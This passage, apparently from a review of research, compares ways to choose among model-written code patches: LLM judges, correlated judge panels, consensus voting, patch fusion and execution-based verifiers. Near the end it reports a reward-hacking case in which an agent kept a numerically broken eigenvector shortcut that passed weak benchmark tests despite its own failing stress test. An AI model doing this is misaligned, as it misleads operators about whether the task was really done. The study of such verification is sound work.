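Tomihari and Ichikawa suggest using some of that computation to generate new candidates. Their method passes the judge's criticisms to the model, which writes up to three new programs before a final round of judging. With Gemma, it solved 18 of the 117 LiveCodeBench problems for which all five original programs were wrong. Selection alone could not have solved those problems. Across 16 tests, including some on maths and other reasoning questions, the method beat selection alone in only nine.

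### Why repetition reduces noise but not bias

Averaging K independent evaluations divides the variance of a judge's noise by K, but its bias stays the same, because every evaluation contains it.

In the query-optimize case, the judge with 20 levels was right 77% of the time, so a majority of 11 evaluations would be right about 98% of the time. But on a patch that the judge usually gets wrong, extra votes would make the wrong verdict more likely.

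We can't tell from a judge's average accuracy which of these cases is more common. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of patches. On 70 of them it picks the correct patch in 80% of calls, and on the other 30 in only 20% of calls. A single call is right 62% of the time on average. With many repeated calls, the majority vote picks the correct patch for the 70 pairs and the wrong patch for the 30, so accuracy levels off at 70%. If the judge had a 62% chance of being right on every pair, a majority of 101 votes would be right more than 99% of the time.

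The results on Terminal-Bench follow this pattern. Sixteen evaluations raised the accuracy of finer scores by 2.8 points, but most of the possible benefit came from the early evaluations. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* attributes the levelling off to shared biases on harder examples. There may be even less noise to remove when judging patches, since the judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* repeated their earlier verdicts about 90% of the time.

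*The Coin Flip Judge?* measures how many votes a judge needs to reach a stable verdict. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's votes went against its majority. All 50 votes agreed on about three in ten questions, but more than a fifth went against the majority on a similar share. Eleven votes were enough, on average, to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time, and the least stable questions needed 15.

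These figures come from older judges and from pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. The order of the answers also varied between votes, so some of the disagreement may reflect position bias. Even so, the figures suggest that a fixed number of repeats is wasteful. A selector can stop early when the first few votes agree, as Trae's does, and use more votes only for close decisions.

The study had no correct answers to compare the votes with, so it shows only that 11 votes recover the judge's usual opinion. The two judges still disagreed on 24% of the questions after each had voted 50 times. Repeated voting made each judge's opinion more stable but did not make the two judges agree more.

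Giving the judge more information can make each vote more accurate, which adding votes cannot do. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a set of SWE-bench patches by Qwen3.6-27B fixed and showed the judge more of the repository. The judge's advantage over chance in pairwise comparisons rose from 4 to 9 percentage points, and recovery rose from 24% to 40%. By their formula, a judge with a 4-point advantage on every pair would need up to 937 independent votes to be right 95% of the time, while one with a 9-point advantage would need at most 185.

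### From one judge to several

If one judge keeps making the same errors, other judges might correct them. The classic argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, each with the same probability, above one half, of being right. If the voters err independently, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If nine such voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time.

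Judges are independent if one judge's mistake on a pair of patches doesn't make another judge more likely to get that pair wrong. This is a strong assumption for language models, which often learn from similar data. If one model picks the wrong patch, the others may well pick it too.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real panels fall short of this assumption. The nine judges came from seven model families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer.

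Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. The average correlation, ρ, was 0.391. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish converts this into an effective number of votes for k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The average of nine judges' votes therefore varies about as much as the average of 2.18 independent votes would. Five judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, and adding more judges could not raise this above about 2.6 (1/ρ).

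Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently. The table includes two more sets of language questions and RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two answers.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
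| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing an answer) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on the first task and better on the other three. These results slightly overstate its advantage, because Kohli identified the best judge using the same items on which it was compared with the panel.

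Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they appeared. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors, which was only slightly higher within a model family than between families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped. Across all four tasks, the reliable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent panel.

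A larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three kinds of language question and found that the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They could raise the accuracy of panels of five or seven by at most 1.1 percentage points by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes. Finding those replacements required items with known answers.

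### Do stronger judges make the same mistakes?

Newer and more accurate judges can overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, began with five small open models, each with two different prompts, which gave them ten judges. On 1,133 pairs of answers from RewardBench, the average error correlation was 0.206, equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. They then compared several panels on 400 of the pairs:

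| Panel | Average judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges were each right 91% to 93% of the time, so their majority was hardly more accurate than the best of them. The panel of 11 had far more effective votes but was slightly less accurate, because nearly half of its members were much weaker. The effective number of votes is a poor target on its own because it measures how much judges' errors overlap, not how often they err.

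Wrong reference labels may explain some of the high correlation among frontier judges. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge erred independently on 5% of pairs, the judges' measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. For judges that err independently on 34% of pairs, the same label errors would produce a correlation of about 0.01. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors hardly changed their results for the small models, but this does not rule out a larger effect for the frontier models.

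Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also distort an evaluation. When ten judges compare two systems on 100 questions, they produce 1,000 votes but cover only 100 questions. On one category of RewardBench, treating the votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 28% of samples where a test based on questions did not.

Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues tested panels on agents' patches. Kohli notes that the correlations could differ for code review. A judge that reads the repository may find evidence that another misses, which would make their errors less alike, but a plausible wrong patch could still mislead every judge.

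### When is a panel worth having?

A panel is most useful when the operator does not know which judge is best. In Kohli's main test, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, while a judge picked at random would have been right 67.5% of the time on average. Finding the best judge requires tasks with known answers, which a team that has just started using an agent may not have.

Panels also work better when their members are about equally accurate. Hossain and colleagues tested the same panels on 300 pairs of answers about safety, on which the frontier models had little advantage. The mixed panel of 11 was right 71.3% of the time, and the three frontier judges 68.0%.

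Adding weaker judges to a clearly better one can lower accuracy, even if all their errors are independent. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 65% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right about 79% of the time. Adding the two weaker judges would help only if each were right more than two-thirds of the time.

The judges that Kudum and colleagues tested on real patches would fail this test. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of GPT-5.5 (73.5% accurate), Grok 4.3 (63.5%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (54.8%) would be right about 71% of the time, less often than GPT-5.5 alone. Adding Mistral Medium 3.5 (54.5%) and weighting the votes would not help either, because even with the best possible weights, GPT-5.5 would overrule the other three when they all agreed.

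Repeated votes by one strong judge may therefore be a better first step than a mixed panel. Trae's selector agents all used the same model, and repeated votes still helped, perhaps because each agent could run different tests and find different evidence.

A panel's disagreements can be useful even when its majority is no better than the best judge. On Kohli's main task, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when unanimous and 63.1% when split. An operator could submit the best judge's choice when the panel agrees and send split decisions to a person.

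## Is judging better than choosing the most common candidate?

The main alternative to a judge is consensus voting, which chooses the most common candidate. When researchers have tried both methods on the same candidates, neither was always better. Consensus voting works when the largest group of matching candidates is correct. It fails when an agent makes the same mistake in most of its attempts. A judge can do better in that case, but only if it recognises the mistake.

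### What counts as the same candidate?

Correct patches for one bug often differ in wording, so a consensus method needs a rule for deciding which candidates match. The main options are:

- Text. Agentless ignores spacing and comments, then counts the patches whose remaining text is identical.
- Syntax trees. Trae groups patches whose code has the same structure, before its judges vote.
- Similarity. Some selectors do not require an exact match. Martinez and Franch describe two that turn each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SIMA picks the patch closest to the others, while CodeShellAgent sorts the patches into clusters and picks the one nearest the centre of the largest.
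- Behaviour. The selector runs every candidate on the same inputs and groups those that give the same outputs. The method in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) requires identical outputs, and gives no answer if the largest group is too small. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) measures how far apart the outputs are, so programs that behave almost alike can share a group.

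*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compared several of these rules on the same programs. Three Gemini models each wrote 50 programs for every task in HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python tasks. The table gives the share of tasks solved by the program each rule chose.

| Rule | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First valid program | 97.0% | 96.3% | 90.9% |
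| Same syntax tree | 95.7% | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| Same outputs, no crashes allowed | 75.0% | 65.9% | 51.8% |
| Best rule that also uses crashes | 98.8% | 96.3% | 92.7% |

The third rule did badly because it discards any program that crashes on even one input. A model wrote the inputs, and a correct program may crash on an input that the task was not meant to cover. The rules in the last row treat a crash as one more kind of output, but even they gained at most 1.8 points over the first valid program, partly because the models already solved nearly every task.

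Behaviour matching also needs inputs that expose differences between programs. On 142 of the tasks, it solved 97% for Gemini 3 Flash with varied inputs written by a model, but 87% with only the examples from the task descriptions.

### Six wrong patches against four correct ones

Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, and the bug report asks that it return `None` instead. An agent writes ten patches. Six contain the same wrong fix, which returns 0 for an empty list. The other four correctly return `None`, but each is written differently.

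| Rule | Size of each group | Patch chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Returns 0 |
| Same behaviour, tested with an empty list | 6, 4 | Returns 0 |
| Same behaviour, tested without an empty list | 10 | Any of the ten |

Running the code shows that the four correct patches give the same results, but they are still outnumbered. Behaviour matching would help if fewer patches made the same mistake. If only three patches returned 0, four were correct and three failed in different ways, text voting would still pick a wrong patch, because that patch has three copies and each correct one has only one. Behaviour matching would pick a correct patch, by four votes to three.

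A judge that checks the patches against the bug report can detect that 0 is the wrong value and choose one of the four. But if the report said only that the function crashes, the judge would have no reason to reject a patch that returns 0.

### When is the most common behaviour correct?

Consensus works only if the correct behaviour is the most common one among the candidates, though it doesn't have to be the majority. If 30% of an agent's patches are correct and the rest fail in seven different ways, at 10% each, the correct group will usually be the largest. More attempts make that more likely, but if 30% are correct and 40% share one mistake, they make the wrong choice more likely.

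*CoSPlay* (2026) proves that if candidates are independent and the correct behaviour is more likely than any single wrong one, the largest group is eventually the correct one as the number of candidates grows. *UCoder* (2025) explains that the second condition might often hold because correct programs all produce the same outputs, while wrong ones fail in different ways. That is plausible when the errors are careless slips, but less so when they come from a misleading bug report, which may push every attempt towards the same error.

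The errors in *Semantic Voting* fit this condition. Across 18 combinations of model, setting and benchmark, behaviour matching missed an available correct program 119 times. These errors came from only 52 tasks, 34 of which caused errors in more than one combination, so they were not mostly bad luck. In 88 of the 119 cases, a single program that the model wrote without random sampling was correct.

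Consensus can fall far short of the oracle on harder problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed up to 10,000 attempts by Llama 3 8B at each of 128 maths problems. At least one attempt was correct for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%. Random choice would have been correct for 27%, so consensus recovered about 23% of the possible gain over random choice.

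### The popularity trap

*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2026) calls consensus that amplifies common wrong answers a "popularity trap". The study tested ten open models from five families, each with roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten candidates per problem, for a pool of 100. A selector could submit ten of them, and the problem counted as solved if any one passed the tests.

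The consensus rule scored each candidate by its total similarity to the others and submitted the ten highest. A second rule submitted the ten lowest. The diversity rule began with the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates, then repeatedly added the candidate farthest from those already chosen. For comparison, a simple rule took the first candidate from each model.

The table shows how many problems each rule solved when CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity in text, syntax and data flow, supplied the scores.

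| Benchmark | Best single model | One from each model | Most similar | Least similar | Diverse | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Java (164 bugs) | 122 | 123 | 69 | 109 | 127 | 141 |
| Defects4J (525 bugs) | 112 | 97 | 25 | 129 | 164 | 205 |
| LiveCodeBench (454 problems) | 155 | 169 | 103 | 107 | 160 | 185 |

Consensus was the worst rule on all three benchmarks. Diversity did best on the two repair benchmarks, but on LiveCodeBench it solved nine fewer problems than taking one candidate from each model.

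The paper reports that diversity reached up to 95% of the pool's potential, which is a share of the oracle's total, not of the possible gain. On HumanEval-Java, for example, diversity solved 129 of the 132 bugs that the five smaller models could solve together, but taking two candidates from each model already solved 112.

The result also depends heavily on allowing ten submissions. The ten most similar candidates are likely to be near-copies of one another, so consensus wastes most of its submissions. In the earlier example, a selector with two submissions would send two copies of the wrong fix under consensus, but could send one wrong patch and one correct patch under a diversity rule. Diversity does not help an operator who can submit only one patch, because it does not identify which candidate is correct. The study is therefore good evidence that models share mistakes, but it does not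 test how well consensus picks a single patch.

### Combining patches instead of choosing one

PatchFusion, the patch-combining method by Yang and colleagues, does produce a single patch. It uses no model or tests when it decides, and always gives the same result for the same candidates. It works in four steps:

1. It merges identical patches and records how many copies there were.
2. It groups patches that change the same files and use similar names, and picks the group with the best overall support. This depends on the number of copies and variants, how similar the patches are, and how few different sets of files they touch.
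3. It picks one patch to represent the group, favouring patches with many copies and patches that resemble the others. In some cases it switches to a better-supported edit in the same part of the code.
4. It splits the patches into small edits and rebuilds the chosen patch from edits that recur across candidates, dropping the unsupported ones. It accepts the new patch only if it passes checks on its size and support.

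Yang and colleagues compared PatchFusion with other selectors on the same candidates. These came from six repair systems for SWE-bench Verified, seven models for SWE-bench Multilingual, and ten attempts by one model for Defects4J. The table gives the number of bugs for which the final patch passed the tests.

| Selector | Verified (500) | Multilingual (300) | Defects4J (371) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 388.0 | 212.3 | 47.3 |
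| Shortest patch | 382 | 209 | 62 |
| Most predictable to a small language model | 390 | 211 | 30 |
| Most common exact patch (Agentless) | 384 | 217 | 74 |
| Most common exact patch, after regression tests | 392 | 222 | 84 |
| Most widely shared changed lines | 397 | 217 | 65 |
| Most similar to the other patches | 403 | 219 | 73 |
| Similarity rankings combined by Borda count | 403 | 219 | 70 |
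| Similarity rankings combined by Copeland's method | 403 | 218 | 71 |
| Similarity rankings combined by MC4 | 400 | 217 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | 396 | 214 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing a new patch | 317 | 183 | 40 |
| PatchFusion | 426 | 236 | 87 |

The oracle would solve 443 bugs on Verified and 263 on Multilingual, so PatchFusion's recovery was 69% and 47%. Picking the patch most similar to the others recovered 27% and 13%, and the judge recovered 15% and 3%. PatchFusion took about 3 milliseconds per bug to choose a patch, and the judge took 1.3 seconds.

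Fusion can beat the oracle, unlike a selector that returns whole patches, because it can succeed even when every candidate is wrong. In one Django bug, the command that opens a database shell wiped the user's environment settings. The repair needed edits in two places, and all six candidates failed. Three got the first edit right and three got the second right. PatchFusion combined the two correct edits into a patch that passed.

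On the two SWE-bench sets, only eight of PatchFusion's correct patches were not among the candidates. Without the fourth step, it would still have solved 421 and 230 bugs, so most of its lead over the other selectors there came from choosing better whole patches. The fourth step mattered more on Defects4J, where it raised the number of bugs solved from 78 to 87.

Having a model combine the candidates was much less successful. On Verified, 96 of the patches that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote could not be applied to the code. For another 92 bugs, its new patch failed although a correct candidate was available.

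PatchFusion still relies on agreement, so it can also choose wrongly when many candidates share a mistake. On Defects4J, where one model wrote every candidate, the first three steps solved 67.7% of the solvable bugs with two candidates but 57.8% with ten. The extra candidates added correct patches faster than PatchFusion could identify them. On Verified, where the candidates came from different systems, the share solved stayed between 92% and 95%.

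### Judges and consensus on the same patches

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) found that judging beat consensus, although PatchFusion's results might suggest the opposite. Two Qwen models wrote 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue. Consensus picked the patch whose text was most similar to the others on average. The judge, GPT-5, read only the issue and one patch at a time, and scored how likely the patch was to be correct.

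The next table compares the two studies, with recovery in brackets. For Yang and colleagues, consensus means the patch most similar to the others.

| Patches | Judge | Random choice | Consensus | Judging | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 | 22.6% | 33.2% (37%) | 37.1% (50%) | 51.4% |
| 16 by Qwen3-Coder-30B | GPT-5 | 39.6% | 47.6% (31%) | 50.2% (41%) | 65.6% |
| Six systems, Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.6% | 80.6% (27%) | 79.2% (15%) | 88.6% |
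| Seven models, Multilingual | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.8% | 73.0% (13%) | 71.3% (3%) | 87.7% |

The judge's quality may explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only slightly better than chance when Kudum and colleagues tested it on pairs of patches, and here it had to choose from all the candidates in a single call. The other study's candidates also favoured consensus because most were correct, whereas most of the Qwen patches were wrong. Consensus led by only seven bugs on Verified and five on Multilingual.

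Giving the judge more information increased its advantage over consensus. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the repository and write a checklist for each issue, which GPT-5 used to grade the patches. Choosing patches by these grades solved 40.6% of issues with the Qwen3-32B patches and 54.2% with the Qwen3-Coder patches.

### Which conditions favour a judge?

Judges have their clearest advantage when correct candidates are rare. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b write 5,000 programs for each part of the problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. They grouped the programs by behaviour and submitted up to 50 per problem. Ranking the groups by size scored 300 out of 600 points, the same as submitting programs at random. Ranking them with a tournament,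 in which a language model compared one program from each group, scored 447, enough for a gold medal. The tournament used about as many tokens as writing the programs.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, measured how the advantage of judging changes as correct answers become more common. They used exam-style and reasoning questions, mostly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both writer and judge. Each of 81,390 tests had eight candidate answers. Random choice was right 42.5% of the time, the most common answer 63.8%, and the judge's first choice 69.0%.

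| Share of the model's answers that were correct | Judge's lead over consensus |
|---|---|
| Under 12.5% | 6.0 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | 7.9 points |
| Over 62.5%, but not all | −3.2 points |

The number of candidates matters too. With two candidates, the judge led by 13.5 points, but consensus has no way to choose between two answers that disagree. With 14 or 16 candidates, neither method was clearly better. Consensus is also easier to apply to multiple-choice questions than to patches, because matching answers are obvious.

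A weak judge may be barely more accurate than a majority vote. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter judge with a majority vote on the same candidate answers. On 500 school maths problems, the judge was right 56.8% of the time and the vote 55.8%. On another set of 30 questions, the judge scored 10 percentage points lower than the vote, a difference of only three questions.

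Even when judges strongly agree, they may have accepted a popular error. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems convinced at least six of eight judges. Judges may also go along with the majority. In another experiment by Ji and colleagues, five agents answered medical questions, read one another's answers and revised their own, and a judge then chose the final answer. When the most common first answer was wrong but another agent had been right, the group still gave that wrong answer 73% of the time.

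### Counting and judging together

Ji and colleagues got their best results by combining the two methods. The judge ranked all eight answers, and each answer then counted as a vote, with more weight for a higher rank. The combined method was right 70.8% to 71.0% of the time, about two percentage points more than the judge's first choice and seven more than consensus.

Suppose the weights from first to last place are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. If the judge puts two correct answers in the top two places, they beat six copies of a wrong answer by 113 to 91. If it puts one correct answer first and the other last, the wrong answer wins by 139 to 65. An outnumbered answer therefore needs consistently high rankings to win.

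The same method could work for patches, but it needs the number of copies of each one, which InfCode-C++ and the later version of Trae discard before the vote.

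## What changes when the judge can run the code?

Most of the judges described so far read a patch and infer what it does. A selector that runs the patch can observe its behaviour directly, though only on the inputs it tries. The extra evidence helps. In CodeMonkeys, an early design, selecting with both tests and a judge worked better than using either alone, and in a 2026 study a judge that ran its own checks chose better than one that only read the agent's record. But running a patch doesn't show what the code should do. The hidden tests that decide which patches count as correct have the same limitation.

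### What a test can show

Suppose again that a function should return `None` for an empty list. A judge that only reads the patch has to predict what the function will return, and it may overlook another function that turns `None` into 0. A test that calls the function with an empty list shows the actual result. But this test doesn't cover lists that contain text, and a careful reader might notice that the patch mishandles them.

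A test also needs an expected result, and the model that writes the test may get it wrong. For example, it may run the patched function, see that it returns 0, and record 0 as the right answer. A wrong patch will then pass. A self-review prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes this as the most common way for a wrong patch to survive review. It tells the agent to work out the right result from the issue before looking at the patch's output.

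Trying out a test does not always reveal its faults. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for model-written checkers, describes a checker that restricted file names. It accepted a good patch and rejected a wrong one and an empty one, but the restriction did not apply to the good patch, so the trial could not show whether the checker would wrongly reject other good patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) sets a stricter standard by measuring whether tests can separate several correct patches for an issue from several incorrect ones. A test that only reproduces the bug may not do this, because a patch that just hides the symptom could also pass.

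Some judges do not run the code. The judge in *Dockerless* (2026) uses tools to explore the repository before scoring a patch, but does not need an environment in which the project runs. One reason to avoid execution is the resources it requires. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) notes that a single training run can involve on the order of 100,000 evaluations of candidate patches.

### CodeMonkeys: tests vote, then a judge decides

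In January 2025, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt each SWE-bench Verified task ten times. Each attempt produced a patch and a script that tests for the bug. The model could run the script on the code before and after its edit, and revise both. The selector then works in three steps:

1. It runs all ten scripts on all ten patches and counts how many scripts each patch passes.
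2. It keeps the three patches with the most passes. If patches tie, it prefers the shorter one.
3. Claude reads the issue, the relevant code and the three patches, and either picks one or writes a new test. After each new test, it sees the output for every patch and for the original code, and then decides again.

The third step lets the judge test the point on which the leading patches differ. The next table compares this design with simpler versions on the same patches. Random choice would solve 45.8% of tasks, and the oracle would solve 69.8%.

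| Selector | Tasks solved | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Test votes only | 53.0% | 30% |
| Judge reads all ten patches | 52.0% | 26% |
| Judge reads the top three | 55.6% | 41% |
| Judge reads the top three and writes tests | 57.4% | 48% |

Tests and reading seem to provide partly different evidence, since combining them worked better than either alone. Some of the benefit may come from giving the judge a shorter list. Letting the judge write more tests raised the number of solved tasks by only nine out of 500, which could be due to chance. In experiments with Trae, a single selector agent with tools likewise did no better than a judge that only read the patches.

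Test voting can fail in the same way as consensus voting. In the earlier example, six patches returned 0 for an empty list and four correctly returned `None`. If each attempt's script tests for whatever its own patch returns, each wrong patch passes six scripts and each correct one passes four. The top three are then all wrong, so no correct patch reaches the judge.

Ehrlich and colleagues also used the third step alone to choose among five finished patches, one from CodeMonkeys and one from each of four leading systems. The chosen patches solved 66.2% of tasks, compared with 60.9% for random choice, 62.8% for the best single system and 80.8% for the oracle, so the step recovered only 27% of the gap between random choice and the oracle. This version had no test vote to narrow the candidates and started with only one example test. The patches were also harder to compare with the first set,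 because each system had already chosen its own best attempt.

### Agent-as-a-Verifier: requirements first, then checks

CodeMonkeys lets the same attempt write both the patch and its test, so one misunderstanding can affect both. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, try to prevent this by keeping the candidate's explanation away from the model that decides what to check. Their system gives six roles to separate model calls, while an ordinary program controls the process and calculates the verdict:

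1. Extract the claims. One model turns the agent's record into a graph of claims, showing which ones depend on others. It does this before any check runs, so the results cannot influence the list.
2. Derive the checks. A second model lists what must be true if each claim is right. For the final result, it sees only the task and basic information about the environment before the agent started. A candidate that merely passes the supplied tests therefore cannot redefine the task as passing those tests.
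3. Challenge the checks. A third model looks for a wrong result that would pass every check, or a right result that would fail one. If it finds either, the second model revises the list.
4. Run the checks. A fourth model proposes a procedure for each check, such as a test, a calculation or an inspection of the files, and a fifth carries it out.
5. Review the evidence. A sixth model decides whether the procedure was faithful and whether the result settles the question. It can order a rerun.
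6. Rank the candidates. The program combines the results for the final claim into one of five verdicts.

From best to worst, the verdicts are:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every check holds, with conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every check holds, but some evidence is weaker |
| Partial | No mandatory check fails, but the evidence leaves at least one requirement unsettled |
| Unverified | A check or its review did not finish, or the only evidence is the agent's own record |
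| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the result breaks a mandatory requirement |

A crash or timeout never counts in a candidate's favour. A failed step in the agent's reasoning does not rule out the final result, because an agent can reach a correct answer by a faulty argument.

The paper is less clear about how it chooses between candidates with the same verdict. In the main text, the candidate that violates fewer optional requirements wins, while in an appendix, the one with the larger share of verified requirements wins.

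### Thirty tasks out of 36

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded attempts, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They replayed each attempt's commands in the official environment to recreate the files it left. All five attempts passed on 50 tasks and none passed on three, so the choice of attempt could affect the result only on the other 36.

For comparison, they used *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, which reads the record without running anything. The table shows the number of tasks solved.

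| Selector | Model | 36 mixed tasks | All 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 74 |
| Reads the record, using token probabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 | about 78 |
| Runs checks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 | 80 |
| Oracle | None | 36 | 86 |

When both used the same model, the judge that ran checks solved six more tasks than the reading judge. It solved only about two more than the best published version of the reading judge. The table has no figure for random choice, so we can't calculate recovery for any of these selectors from it.

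The strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks only one of the two GPT-5.6 Luna selectors solved. If the reading judge solved none that the other missed, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 32. If the six-task lead came from nine wins and three losses, it would arise by chance about one time in seven.

The scoring rule also favours the system that runs checks. A task counts as solved if any candidate tied for first place passed the benchmark's tests. Two verified candidates always tie, under either description of the tie-breaker, because neither has failed or missing requirements. The system can verify both a wrong candidate and a correct one and still get full credit, even though an operator would have to choose between them. The reading judge's averaged scores probably tie much less often.

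Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the 30 successes involved ties, so the size of this advantage is unknown. If 12 of them had a tie for first place split evenly between passing and failing candidates, breaking the ties at random would lose six of those successes on average and erase the lead over the reading judge with the same model.

They attribute the lead partly to the reading judge's closely packed scores, 77% of which fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The narrow range matters because small random errors can more easily change the order of scores that are close together.

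### Why it missed six

The six misses have three causes, with two tasks each:

- Circular evidence. The system verified a failing candidate by checking it against the agent's own work. In a database-recovery task, for example, it compared the recovered contents with the database that the agent had repaired.
- Overly literal reading. The system refuted the only passing candidate. In a video-processing task, the instructions named three libraries, and the system rejected a program for also importing `sys`, a standard part of Python.
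- Checks that could not run. One task needed an image-segmentation model that the test environment could not run. Every candidate came out as unverified, so the tie-breaker decided.

A stronger model fixed some of these errors. Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to rejudge tasks on which GPT-5.6 Luna was known to have erred. On one task, which asked for the fifth-most-similar document to a query, Luna had verified a wrong answer because it relied on the agent's own ranking, and refuted a right one because no output showed the version number of a required library. Terra rated the wrong answer partial and the right one verified, but it repeated the mistakes about the database and `sys`. Because the comparison included only tasks that Luna had misjudged, it does not show whether Terra makes new errors on others.

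The same checks can help an agent while it is still working. When the system returned counterexamples during the run, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. Runs took about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether the agent could have done as well with the same extra time but no checks.

### A program that passed the tests but broke the requirement

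One Terminal-Bench task asks for a fast program that finds the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector. An eigenvector v is a vector that the matrix A only scales, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor, so Av = λv. The task requires Av and λv to be nearly equal according to a standard function in NumPy, a Python numerical library.

One candidate used a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices. If the top row is a and b, and b is not zero, it returned the eigenvector [b, λ − a]. This is correct in exact arithmetic. But the system tried 4,083 arrays and found one that broke it:

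A = [−5.4 × 10²³, −5.4 × 10²³; −0.53, 0.93]

λ differs from a by less than 1, but near 5.4 × 10²³ the numbers the program could store are about 67 million apart. The program therefore stored λ and a as the same number, calculated λ − a as zero, and returned the vector [−1, 0]. The second entry of Av was 0.53, while the second entry of λv was 0. The requirement was achievable, since NumPy's own method met it on this matrix.

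The benchmark had accepted the program. Its two correctness tests use the same random seed, so they check only one matrix of each size. Its speed test generates 100 more of each size but never checks the answers.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking because the program earned the benchmark's reward without properly doing the task. The agent kept the shortcut even though its own stress test had reported a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix, which makes this harder to describe as an ordinary mistake with extreme numbers.

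The program violates the written requirement but passes the benchmark's tests, so refuting it is an error by the benchmark's standard. In the selection study, refuting such a program could only lower the system's score.

### How often are passing patches wrong?

Hidden tests for real repositories have similar gaps. Yu and colleagues describe some tests that never run the code a patch changes, and others that run it but accept the wrong behaviour. Their stronger tests rejected about one in five previously accepted patches.

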